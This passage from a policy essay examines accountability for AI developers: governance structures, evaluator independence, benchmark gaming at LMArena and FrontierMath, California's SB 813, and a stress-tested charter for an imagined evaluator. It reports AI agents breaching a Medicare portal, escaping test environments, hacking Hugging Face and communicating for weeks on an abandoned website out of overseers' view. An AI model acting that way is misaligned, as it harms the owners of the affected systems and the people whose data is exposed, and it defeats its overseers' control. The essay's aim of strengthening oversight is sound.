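The companies argue that without special governance structures, investors would push them to release models too early or spend too little on safety. Anthropic can cite trustees who gain nothing from a higher share price and a founders' share that prevents a hostile buyer from taking over the general vote. OpenAI can cite a foundation that appoints the whole board and terms that two public officials accepted.

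Critics disagree about whether owners have too little power or too much. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that OpenAI had repeated a mistake made at Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker whose independent board kept control of its social mission after Unilever bought the company. When that board ended sales in Israeli settlements in 2021, several American states sold Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion. Fried complained that the board could do whatever it wanted, whatever the cost to the owner, who could not easily remove it. Anthropic's critics worry instead that owners and founders can remove too much.

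Both objections are reasonable, and answering one tends to strengthen the other. The choice depends on whose judgement poses the greater risk. Anthropic's founders have protected themselves well against outside investors, but this also removed stockholders as a check on them. The remaining check is the trust, which works only as long as the founders cannot gather the votes to change it. Raising the failsafe's threshold, and requiring votes from stockholders who are neither founders nor employees, would keep a way to remove bad trustees without giving that power to the people the trustees oversee.

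Competition limits what any such structure can achieve, because a trustee or foundation director can refuse to follow a rival but has no power over it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asked in ABC News whether developers would relax their safeguards as openly available Chinese models drew users away.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

In 2026 Anthropic clashed with the US government over restrictions on the use of its models. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

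In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

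The government has a legitimate interest in knowing that a supplier will not change or switch off a model during a military operation that relies on it. But a company that holds the weights needs that same power to correct a dangerous fault or withdraw a model that people are misusing. If having this power counts against a supplier, companies have a reason to give it up. A contract that required notice before any change, and barred changes during an operation except in an emergency, would have addressed the risk more narrowly.

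This dispute also differs from the .org case, in which an attorney general held ICANN to its stated purpose. The Pentagon was a dissatisfied customer that could also use government power to penalise its supplier. Judges did review the Pentagon's decision, but they never reviewed Becerra's letter. The split between the two courts suggests that a company's protection may depend heavily on which law an official chooses to use.

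### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) in Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

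OpenAI has been fairly open about such failures. Fortune reported in October that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by the 16th. Publishing cases helps researchers, but it is not accountability in Bovens's sense if the company decides when to explain itself and to whom. The foundation and the two attorneys general give Australians no right to an explanation, since none of them answers to Australia.

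A fixed deadline for reporting breaches would be a better safeguard than another board committee. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model to the Commission within five days of learning about it. Australia waited about three months for a report. The code would not have helped Australia directly, because the reports go to European officials. A general rule should also require the developer to tell the owner of the affected system, who can close the gap and warn the people whose data was exposed. Early reports will sometimes be wrong, so the rule should let the developer correct them without penalty.

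### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). That is €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

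These powers avoid two weaknesses of the companies' own structures. Stockholders cannot vote them away, and the Commission does not need a company's consent to use them. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which protects them from an official who goes too far.

The first large test may come soon. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web had reported that some lawyers thought the AI Act's research exemption covered such testing.

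That argument matters more than the size of any fine. A developer can still contain most mistakes in the weeks or months when it holds a new model's weights but has not yet sold access to the model. If the exemption covers everything before a sale, the Commission's powers begin after the best time to use them. The case for the exemption, that officials should not supervise every experiment, is much less persuasive once an experiment has led to a break-in on someone else's computer.

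### Once the weights are public

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that releases them gives up the control that trustees, directors and officials would otherwise try to influence. OpenAI's safety committee could not halt a release that had already happened, and if the trust replaced four of Anthropic's directors, the new directors could not withdraw existing copies. Judges could still award compensation and order known hosts to take the model down, and the Commission could fine the developer and act against companies offering the model in Europe.

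Publishing model weights strengthens other accountability mechanisms. A hospital that uses an open model can move it to another host if the first one raises its prices or shuts down, whereas ICANN's users have no ready substitute. The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic would also no longer apply, since a developer cannot alter a copy that the customer runs. Outside researchers can test the weights without permission, and a later review team can repeat the tests on the same model. Neither group can see the training data or the discussions that led to the release unless the developer discloses them.

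Open release makes users less dependent on the developer, but it also makes the decision to release far more important. This is worthwhile when a model could do little harm, and a formal consent procedure would then mostly cause delay. If a model could give substantial help to an attacker, the decision needs the approval of someone who has seen the evidence and does not profit from the release. The developer could gather that evidence in stages, first giving access to outside testers and then selling access over the internet for some months. It could withdraw the model at either stage if the results were bad.

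## Bodies that test and certify models

Outside testers can supply much of the evidence for a release decision, but the developer usually decides what they may see, and some testers earn money from developers. A hospital or an insurer cannot check a tester's work the way registries check PTI's, so someone else needs to be able to hold the tester to account.

### Who tests models and who pays them

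METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It relies mainly on donations. It has taken no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it uses developers' models free of charge. METR's founder, Barnes, described a looser rule in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, which allowed gifts from a developer's employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who oversee it, and also offers monitoring software.

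Epoch AI makes benchmarks, standard sets of problems for comparing models. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $47.8 million in gifts since June 2022 from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. That is about 96% of the donations for which the list gives an amount. Epoch AI also takes on projects for developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

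The best-known ranking sites are businesses. LMArena ranks models by users' votes, and investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and sells subscriptions and commissioned research. Governments also test models through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which helps fund METR.

| Type | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication | Who relies on the results |
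|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Mostly donors and governments; developers supply free use of models | The developer, for unreleased models and internal records | The evaluator, within limits agreed with the developer | Officials, the public, developers |
| Benchmark makers, such as Epoch AI | Mostly donors; developers pay for some projects | The developer before release; nobody's permission needed afterwards | The benchmark maker, unless a contract restricts it | Researchers, investors, developers' marketing |
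| Ranking sites, such as LMArena and Artificial Analysis | Investors and customers, including developers | As for benchmarks | The site; developers could keep results for unreleased versions private | Buyers, investors, journalists |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Mostly developers, by agreement; the European Commission can insist | The government | Officials, developers |
| Verifiers under California's SB 813 (none yet) | The company under assessment may pay | That company | The law does not require publication of the results | Customers, insurers, courts |

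Even an evaluator that takes no company money can share donors, friends and opinions with the people it assesses. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025. Such ties do not prove capture; for that, a critic would have to show that an evaluator's findings regularly favoured its donors' companies over their rivals.

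### Private testing at LMArena

A user of LMArena writes a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. A lead of 100 points means voters are expected to prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time.

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation on LMArena's leaderboard, where it ranked second. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted the leaderboard's policy the way LMArena expected developers to.

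Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a small group of developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta, Google and Amazon had benefited most, and Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered their own private versions and found that choosing the one with the highest score helped even when the versions were identical or nearly so. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the site.

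LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It argued that any developer could submit more versions, so one that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. It also said it made no sense to list scores for models that the public could not use.

If ten identical models each received 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the random error in each score would be about 6 points, and the highest score would average about 10 points too high. Most of the simulated 100-point gain must therefore come from real differences between versions. This supports LMArena's view that developers were choosing better models, at least by its voters' standards.

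But models can learn what those voters like without becoming more useful elsewhere. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes this risk as overfitting to the formats and subjects popular on the site. A buyer who saw Maverick in second place also could not know how many versions Meta had tried. LMArena could have removed the luck by scoring the chosen version again on new votes, and could have published the number of private attempts beside each score.

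*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* examines leaderboards whose operators keep their test questions secret, such as Scale AI's. Secrecy stops developers from training on the questions, but outsiders then have to trust the operator. In June 2025 Meta, whose models were on Scale AI's leaderboard, bought 49% of the company for about $14.3 billion.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them; earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known it was involved.

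Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, admitted that "we made a mistake in not being more transparent". He said the contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding some back to check whether OpenAI had done so.

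When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems, less than the December version had. The December version had used more computing power, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems, so the gap does not show that OpenAI cheated. But for six weeks, readers had believed the benchmark was independent of AI developers, and a private contract had prevented Epoch AI from correcting them.

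Epoch AI now promises to disclose research sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to its data, and says it values editorial independence highly. Its list of engagements includes two more FrontierMath projects with OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of the data. The list may omit engagements worth less than $30,000.

### When the developer limits the investigation

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation and given the investigators data from only one week of the operation. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's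 had communicated for weeks. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the investigators' requests, and called for mandatory independent audits.

The investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to an article reproduced in the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR could probably have paid for them, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it could not have obtained OpenAI's records from anyone else, so it depended on OpenAI much more for access than for money.

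Developers have since promised more. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Its other evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, which formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large companies adopt its models. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic as a customer, but a harsh assessment could hurt a product Accenture helps to sell.

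On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive promised employee-level access. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements are valuable but fall short of the promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what the team may see. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that those limits may leave Apollo unable to say whether the models would act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

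Evaluators need access during development because testing the finished model is too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Developers also have a legitimate reason to be cautious about granting access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

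Evaluators with access have still published critical findings. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers wrote of an Anthropic risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." They criticised its analysis and thought its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic gave METR deeper access a few months later, so a critical review need not end the relationship. Outsiders rarely learn about evaluators whom a developer chose not to invite, so this evidence is incomplete.

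### California's licensed verifiers

California has gone furthest towards giving private evaluators legal status. An early version of Senate Bill 813, from March 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would give developers civil immunity. CalMatters' later summary, *SB 813* (2026), instead describes a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

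The presumption would have made a certificate extremely valuable to the company paying for it, and a lenient certifier would have had many customers. Legislators dropped it. In August 2026 they also removed a proposed standards commission and the state's duty to write minimum safety standards. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the August changes but still thought it was too early for one state to create its own system.

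The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must also write procedures for suspending these organizations or ending their designation, for example over false statements or conflicts of interest. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

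SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier. A court may consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm, but the audit does not settle the case. Each verifier must report yearly on its methods and any changes in funding that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. These redaction rules are stricter than ICANN's, though the annual report need not contain any audit results.

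The law gives neither developers nor injured outsiders a way to appeal against an audit. It also requires the agency to include engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that advise it on the criteria. Their knowledge will be useful, and they can check one another's claims. But they may all prefer an easy audit, so the groups' published report should identify who proposed each requirement.

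### AVERI's auditing standards

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) summarises his aim as stopping AI companies from grading themselves. AVERI is a think tank that works on how audits should be done and who could demand them. According to The Decoder, it had raised $7.5 million by its launch, partly from AI company employees. METR refuses money from such employees. They may want tougher audits than their employers do, but their savings may also depend on the companies' share prices.

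In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines an audit as outsiders verifying what a developer says about its safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. In *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), he argues for auditing the whole organisation instead of one model at a time. This would help with failures that a test of the model alone could miss, such as weak monitoring inside a company.

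Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. If a report named its level, an insurer could judge how much the auditors could have discovered. Investigators who saw only one week of records from a longer operation could draw only a weak conclusion, however skilled they were.

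These levels are not binding. The Decoder reports that Brundage hopes business customers and insurers will demand audits even if governments do not. Insurers would have a direct interest in accuracy, because they would pay claims if a dangerous model passed. Customers have less leverage when they badly want the best model available.

### The example of the rating agencies

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors paid for ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began to charge the borrowers. A bank that wanted to sell a new mortgage security could approach several agencies and hire the one with the most favourable view. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

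SB 813 lets the assessed company pay its verifier at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This prevents the most direct form of bribery, but it would not have solved the agencies' problem, because a lenient agency's reward was the next contract, which the first contract did not have to mention.

The comparison has limits. Investors eventually learned which mortgages had defaulted, whereas a catastrophic misuse of AI may be so rare that a careless evaluator looks accurate for years. Errors in AI testing also have causes other than money. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science as well as the evaluators' independence.

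### Paying evaluators without letting developers choose them

ICANN's registries supply most of its income, but the fees are fixed and no single registry decides whether ICANN gets next year's budget. Developers could pay for evaluations in a similar way, through a levy based on their revenue or computing power. A separate body would choose each model's evaluator from a list of qualified ones, so evaluators could not expect to win more work from a developer by being lenient. The levy would also pay for evaluators' use of the models, replacing gifts such as OpenAI's credits.

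In 2010 the US Senate voted 64–35 to have an independent board choose which agencies rated certain securities. Congress settled for a study instead, and the board was never created. The rating agencies had objected that being assigned work would reduce their incentive to improve it. A body that assigned evaluators for AI models could address this objection by giving more work to those whose past findings had held up in later tests. It would also become the obvious target for capture, so neither developers nor a single foundation should appoint most of its members.

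### Publishing methods and refusals

An evaluator has to keep some test questions private, since developers could train on them, but it can publish how it chose the questions, how many attempts each model had, who paid for the testing, and which results it left out. For a risk assessment, it should also publish a list of what it asked to see and what the developer refused.

Apollo Research has secured part of this from OpenAI, which agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". It seems to have worked, because the public knew about the restrictions in the first weeks of the pilot. Every access agreement should contain the same right, and none should let a developer hide who paid, as the FrontierMath contract did. A developer could still withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive records, but it would have to say publicly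 that it was withholding them.

More access does not automatically produce better findings, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Before starting work inside a company, an evaluator should therefore write down what it will test and which results would change its conclusion. Otherwise it could spend months reading documents and then report only that it had found no cause for alarm.

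### A second test by someone else

A second evaluator can catch the first one's mistakes and makes the first replaceable. But the second test adds less if the developer limits both evaluators' access in the same way. Suppose an evaluator with full access has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and the developer's limits hide that ability from evaluators in 10% of cases. A single evaluator would miss it 28% of the time. Two evaluators working separately under the same limits would both miss it about 14% of the time. If they worked under different limits, each hiding the ability independently of the other, both would miss it about 8% of the time.

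The numbers are invented, but they show why the second body should negotiate its own access. Repeating every test would be expensive, so the second body could repeat a random sample, along with any result that decides whether a model is released. The developer would have to preserve the tested version and its settings. Epoch AI's result for o3 was hard to compare with OpenAI's partly because they tested different versions of the model.

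### Who could appeal, and against what

A developer should be able to appeal if an evaluator made an error, such as testing the wrong version or misreading a log. A false alarm could drive away customers or delay a useful model. Outsiders need the same right to challenge a finding that is too lenient. The Intellectual Property Constituency lost because ICANN requires challengers to show individual harm, a rule that would also exclude a researcher who found a dangerous flaw but was not harmed by it. A better rule would require challengers to present evidence, such as a failed attempt to reproduce the result or a conflict of interest that the evaluator did not disclose.

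The appeal panel should not be able to set a new score, because its members, like ICANN's arbitrators in the .web case, could recognise a faulty procedure without knowing what a proper one would have found. They could order a correction, or a new test by a different evaluator with specified access. If a developer refused that access, the panel should publish the refusal and withdraw any favourable finding that depended on the missing evidence.

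### Would developers use appeals to delay bad findings?

Altanovo's second arbitration over .web lasted three years and ended without a ruling. A developer facing a bad test report would have good reason to use an appeal for delay in the same way if the report stayed secret during the appeal. If the developer released a new model every month, it would need to delay publication by only 30 days to replace the model before customers read about its faults.

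The objection rules out appeals before publication, but not after it. European rules give a company one full working day to check a credit rating for factual errors before the agency publishes it. AI evaluators could allow two working days, since their reports are longer. The developer could point out mistakes and passages that would help an attacker, but the evaluator would have the final say on the text. The evaluator would then publish the finding with the developer's reply. Any appeal would come after publication, and the finding would stay public, marked as disputed, until the panel ruled.

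An evaluator that discovers a method for breaking into other systems should still publish its conclusion, but give the details only to people who can fix the weakness. A developer might exaggerate the danger of publishing to hide an embarrassing result, so the panel, not the developer, should decide within a few days whether to keep anything secret for longer.

Where a law or contract requires a satisfactory evaluation before release, the developer has to wait while its appeal is heard, and the delay harms it. A rival could also challenge a favourable finding just to delay a competitor's release, much as a losing bidder can hold up a domain. An outsider's appeal should therefore not stop a release unless the panel finds a serious question about irreversible harm. This exception would usually apply to the publication of model weights.

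Developers could also retaliate outside the appeal by ending an evaluator's access or suing it. Cloud Innovation's cases against AFRINIC show how much litigation can cost a small nonprofit even when many of the claims fail. Access agreements could run for a fixed term that a developer cannot shorten because of a finding, and the levy could pay for the evaluator's legal defence. No private agreement can remove the threat completely, but an evaluator with several sources of work and money is better able to publish anyway.

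## A worked charter, tested against failure scenarios

An evaluator whose finding decides whether a developer may release a model would need rules that still work when someone tries to defeat them. The designers of ICANN's 2016 reforms tried to check their rules in advance by listing things that could go wrong and working through what would happen in each case under ICANN's existing and proposed rules.

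### How the stress tests worked

The working group behind the reforms gathered its scenarios from public comments. CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 15* (2016) numbers 37 of them, though Drazek and colleagues later counted 38. The group sorted the first 26 into five categories:

- financial crisis or insolvency (five tests);
- failure to meet operational expectations (five);
- lawsuits and new laws (four);
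- failure of accountability within ICANN, including capture (nine);
- failure of accountability to outsiders, for example if ICANN left a country to escape lawsuits there (three).

It added the other eleven after later comments and requests, including four from NTIA.

Each test describes an event and its consequences, lists the existing and proposed safeguards side by side, and gives a verdict on each set, such as "adequate" or "inadequate". The group did not estimate how likely any event was, because it only wanted to know whether the community could challenge ICANN's response. It found that its own proposals would not adequately protect the manager of a country domain from a government that wanted to take the domain away, and that they might not be enough if ICANN's income fell severely for a long time.

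The exercise also led the group to have periodic reviews written into the bylaws. The reviews had been required by the Affirmation of Commitments, a 2009 agreement, and Test 14 covered the possibility that ICANN would cancel it.

### Two predictions and what happened

In Test 13, someone uses the complaint procedures so heavily that ICANN can no longer make decisions. The group recognised that cheaper and wider arbitration would make this easier. It thought the risk would be lower if arbitrators could dismiss frivolous or abusive claims and the rules limited how long cases lasted.

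The dispute over .web lasted ten years, from the auction in July 2016 to July 2026. Afilias filed its first case 28 months after the auction, and the case lasted 30 months. Afilias then spent seven months trying to reopen the ruling. After the ruling became final, the board took 16 months to decide, as Domain Incite reported. The second case began three months later and lasted 36 months.

Arbitrators penalised Afilias only for the seven months. CircleID's *IRP Panel Sanctions Afilias, Clears the Way for ICANN to Decide .web* (2021) explains that the arbitration rules let a party ask for clarification, or for a decision on a claim the arbitrators had missed, but not for a rehearing. A rule against frivolous claims could not have prevented the first case, because Afilias won it. The group had also considered only delays that complainants cause, but ICANN caused much of this one.

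In Test 22, the board breaks the bylaws or refuses to accept a ruling. Before the transition, ICANN risked losing the IANA contract if the board did either. The group judged the new rules adequate without that threat "because the community has power to recall the Board".

The board broke the bylaws when it missed the deadline for the accountability review, but nobody tried to recall it. A recall needs support from four of the five groups, and ALAC could not find one ally for a much milder request. Dismissing almost every director over a late review would have been out of proportion, so the board had little reason to fear it. The group that tested the bylaws against failure scenarios had checked that the recall power existed, but had not asked who would use it.

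It also wrongly stated that the new arbitration process "enables a reversal of that decision". The bylaws do not let arbitrators cancel a decision. Since then, the board has not openly defied a ruling, but it has complied slowly, a possibility the test did not cover.

Drazek and colleagues scored the tests more generously. For example, they compared Test 4, on new laws, with the European Union's data protection regulation of 2018. ICANN's contracts had required companies to publish domain holders' contact details. The board issued temporary rules to remove the conflict with the regulation, and ICANN avoided fines. Drazek and colleagues wrote that the original analysis had found the community's new powers adequate for such an event, but the working group had written that the measures "might still be inadequate". Nobody used the new powers, and the good outcome came from the board's own decision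 and later policy work.

### A charter for an imaginary evaluator

Suppose a law forbids developers to sell access to their most capable models, or release the weights, until a nonprofit called the Institute finds that they meet published safety limits. The law also makes developers fund the Institute and obey its arbitrators, since a charter alone binds only the body that adopts it. The Institute and all the figures below are invented.

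| Clause | Rule | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Developers pay a levy of $60 million a year, in advance, into a separate trust. None pays more than 25%. The Institute keeps a $30 million reserve. | ICANN depends on fees from the industry it oversees |
| Board seats | Developers, organisations that use AI, researchers and civil society choose two directors each, and those eight choose a ninth. Directors cannot change a finding. They stay until replaced, and arbitrators fill any seat left empty for 30 days. | AFRINIC had too few directors to hold a meeting |
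| Powers of the four groups | One group can call a public hearing within 14 days. Three can remove a director, and three must approve any change to the charter. | ALAC could not get a forum without a second group |
| Who can challenge | Anyone with evidence, even if the finding did not harm them. One arbitrator screens the challenge within five days. | ICANN rejected a complaint about the Grant Program for lack of individual harm |
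| Arbitrators | Twelve are in place before the first test. | ICANN named its standing panel eight years after the transition |
| Interim orders | One arbitrator can stop a release within three days of a request. Developers must wait seven days after a favourable finding before publishing weights. | .africa went live during DCA's lawsuit |
| Deadlines | 45 days for a finding, 30 for a ruling and 10 for the Institute to comply. | Arbitrations against ICANN took years |
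| Remedies | Arbitrators can cancel a finding and order a new test, but cannot pass or fail a model themselves. | Afilias and Namecheap won rulings that changed little |
| Claimants' costs | A $6 million annual fund, paid from the levy, covers up to $150,000 per challenge, win or lose, unless the claim is abusive. | Arbitration against ICANN can cost millions |
| Late reviews | Outsiders review the Institute every three years. Directors lose their fees from the first day of delay, and after 30 days the arbitrators appoint the reviewers. | ICANN missed its 2023 deadline without penalty |
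| Threats and demands | The Institute publishes any attempt to influence a finding within five days. | ICANN kept its decision to wait over .web from Afilias |
| Standby evaluator | A second body repeats one test in ten. It takes over any case in which the Institute misses a deadline, and all cases if the Institute fails. A separate trust holds $10 million for the handover. | Nobody has practised replacing PTI |

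The charter's deadlines have no exceptions. If one passes without a finding, the model stays unreleased and the standby evaluator takes over the test. ICANN's bylaws, by contrast, require a board committee to advise on a complaint within 30 days "unless impractical", and the board to decide within 45 days "or as soon thereafter as feasible". Even the urgent procedure, which gives the committee seven days to advise, allows more time if seven days is not feasible.

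The interim-order clause is based on the ICDR's *Interim Supplementary Procedures ICANN Independent Review Process*, which also give urgent requests to a single arbitrator. The replacement reviewers are a more important part of the penalty for a late review than the lost fees, because a wealthy director might give up a fee to avoid an embarrassing report.

### The largest funder threatens to leave

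The Institute fails a model, and the developer, which pays $15 million a year, threatens to stop paying. The Institute publishes the threat by day 5. It keeps working because the trust already holds the year's money. If the developer misses its next payment, the Institute stops testing its models 30 days later. The developer then cannot legally release new ones, so withholding payment would hurt it more than the Institute.

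A developer willing to give up the country's market could still leave. The reserve would cover the lost $15 million for two years, giving the board time to cut costs or seek a higher levy from the other developers.

The charter offers much less protection if all the developers lobby the legislature for a lower levy. The 25% cap limits any one company's influence, but the industry still supplies all the money. A lower cap would not change that, and it might be impossible to apply because a 10% cap needs at least ten large payers.

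### A developer withholds access

On day 0 the Institute gives the developer a list of the records and access it needs. The developer has ten days to provide them or ask an arbitrator to remove an unnecessary request, and the arbitrator rules by day 20. The Institute publishes any refusal. The 45 days for testing begin only when access is complete, so stalling delays the developer's own release. A developer that does not provide access gets no favourable finding.

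The charter fails if the developer never asks to release the model. The developer could use the model internally for months without a test, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can harm outsiders during development. The law could also require a finding before internal use, but the Institute would then have to test models that change every day. It would need far more staff, and perhaps a permanent team at each developer.

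A developer can also conceal a record that the Institute does not know about. Protecting employees who report the concealment would help more than another deadline.

### A government demands a result

A minister privately tells the Institute to pass a model that the army wants. The directors have no power to change the finding, so the testers carry on. The Institute publishes the demand by day 5, and any one group can then force a public hearing by day 19. The minister can submit evidence like anyone else, or go to court. The Institute's chief executive can tell the minister, as ICANN told Ukraine, that the rules do not allow the request.

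The charter fails again if the government can issue a secret order or change the law. The Institute might have to produce a false finding and say nothing. A standby evaluator in another country could expose the false finding, but it repeats only one test in ten, so there is a 90% chance that it would not have tested the same model. Repeating every test would catch more of these cases, but it would roughly double the cost of testing and require developers to trust a foreign body with their most valuable models.

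### The board ignores a ruling

The Institute passes a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. During the seven-day wait, a researcher finds that the testers skipped a required test.

| Day | Who acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher files a challenge and asks for an interim order | The fund will pay for a lawyer if the challenge passes screening |
| 3 | One arbitrator grants the order | The developer may not publish the weights |
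| 5 | The arbitrator finishes screening | The challenge proceeds |
| 30 | Three arbitrators rule | They cancel the favourable finding and order a new test |
| 40 | The board has done nothing | The case passes to the standby evaluator |
| 85 | The standby evaluator finishes the test | Its finding replaces the Institute's |

The board gains nothing by ignoring the ruling, because the model stays unreleased and another body does the work. Three groups can still remove the directors responsible, but the researcher does not have to wait for them to agree.

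If the researcher had found the mistake a month after publication, the same ruling would have come too late to recall the weights. The seven-day wait gives critics a chance to act before publication, but a week is short for anyone who has not already studied the model.

### The Institute runs out of money

A developer sues the Institute for billions of dollars, and legal fees drain the reserve. On the day the reserve falls below $15 million, enough for three months, the Institute must announce it. The directors publish a rescue plan by day 14. If the arbitrators find the plan inadequate, the standby evaluator takes all new cases from day 30 and the remaining open cases by day 60, so testing continues even if the Institute closes. If too few directors remain to hold a meeting, the senior arbitrator can instruct the Institute's lawyers, so that the Institute does not go unheard in court as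 AFRINIC did.

This plan depends on the standby evaluator having money when the Institute has none. The $10 million would pay for about two months at the Institute's normal rate of spending. If the whole AI industry's income collapsed, the levy could no longer support either body, much as ICANN's reformers feared would happen to ICANN. A court might also freeze the trust, regardless of the charter's terms.

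### Easier challenges and easier harassment

The screening rule determines how many invalid challenges the Institute must hear in order to hear the valid ones. Suppose people file 100 challenges a year, ten of them valid, and each challenge that passes screening costs the fund $150,000.

| | Strict screening | Lenient screening |
|---|---|---|
| Valid challenges heard, out of 10 | 6 | 9.5 |
| Invalid challenges heard, out of 90 | 4.5 | 27 |
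| Annual cost to the fund | $1.6 million | $5.5 million |

Lenient screening costs about $1.1 million for each additional valid challenge, which is cheap if the challenge stops a dangerous release. But the $6 million fund can pay for only 40 challenges a year, so a rival could exhaust it by arranging four additional plausible challenges. Limiting each claimant to two funded challenges a year would help, though a determined company could find several people to file for it.

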